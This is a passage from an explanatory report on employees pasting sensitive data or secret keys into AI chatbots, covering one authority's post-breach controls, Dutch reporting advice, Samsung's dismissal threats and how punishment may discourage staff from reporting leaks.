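The state's recovery minister, Janelle Saffin, ordered an expert review, which called for clearer decision-making, more practical policies and more regular data security checks. The authority has since adopted its own data breach policy, restricted manual downloads from the grant application system, and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. The download limit may prove the most useful of these changes because it can stop a contractor from exporting 12,000 rows to paste elsewhere.

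### Whether the engineer reports it

The response can't start until somebody knows about the paste. If the engineer used a personal account on a phone, colleagues may have no way to notice it.

Official advice relies on staff to report what they have shared. VGN (2025) tells Dutch care workers who have shared sensitive data with a chatbot to report it to the right person as a data breach. The Dutch regulator recommends making it easy for staff to report phishing, for instance with a button in the email program, and an employer could provide something similar for reporting pastes. Neither source has data on whether people report more when their employer promises not to punish them.

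Threatening to fire people who paste secrets, as Samsung did after its leaks, seems likely to discourage reporting. An engineer who expects to lose their job has an obvious reason to delete the chat and say nothing, which removes the evidence and leaves the key working. The threat may also stop some people from pasting secrets in the first place, so an employer has to weigh that benefit against getting fewer reports.

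An employer with monitoring software could test whether staff report more of their own pastes after it promises not to discipline people for honest mistakes. It would compare the share of detected pastes reported by the staff who made them before and after the promise. The test would miss pastes from personal phones, where a report from the engineer matters most.
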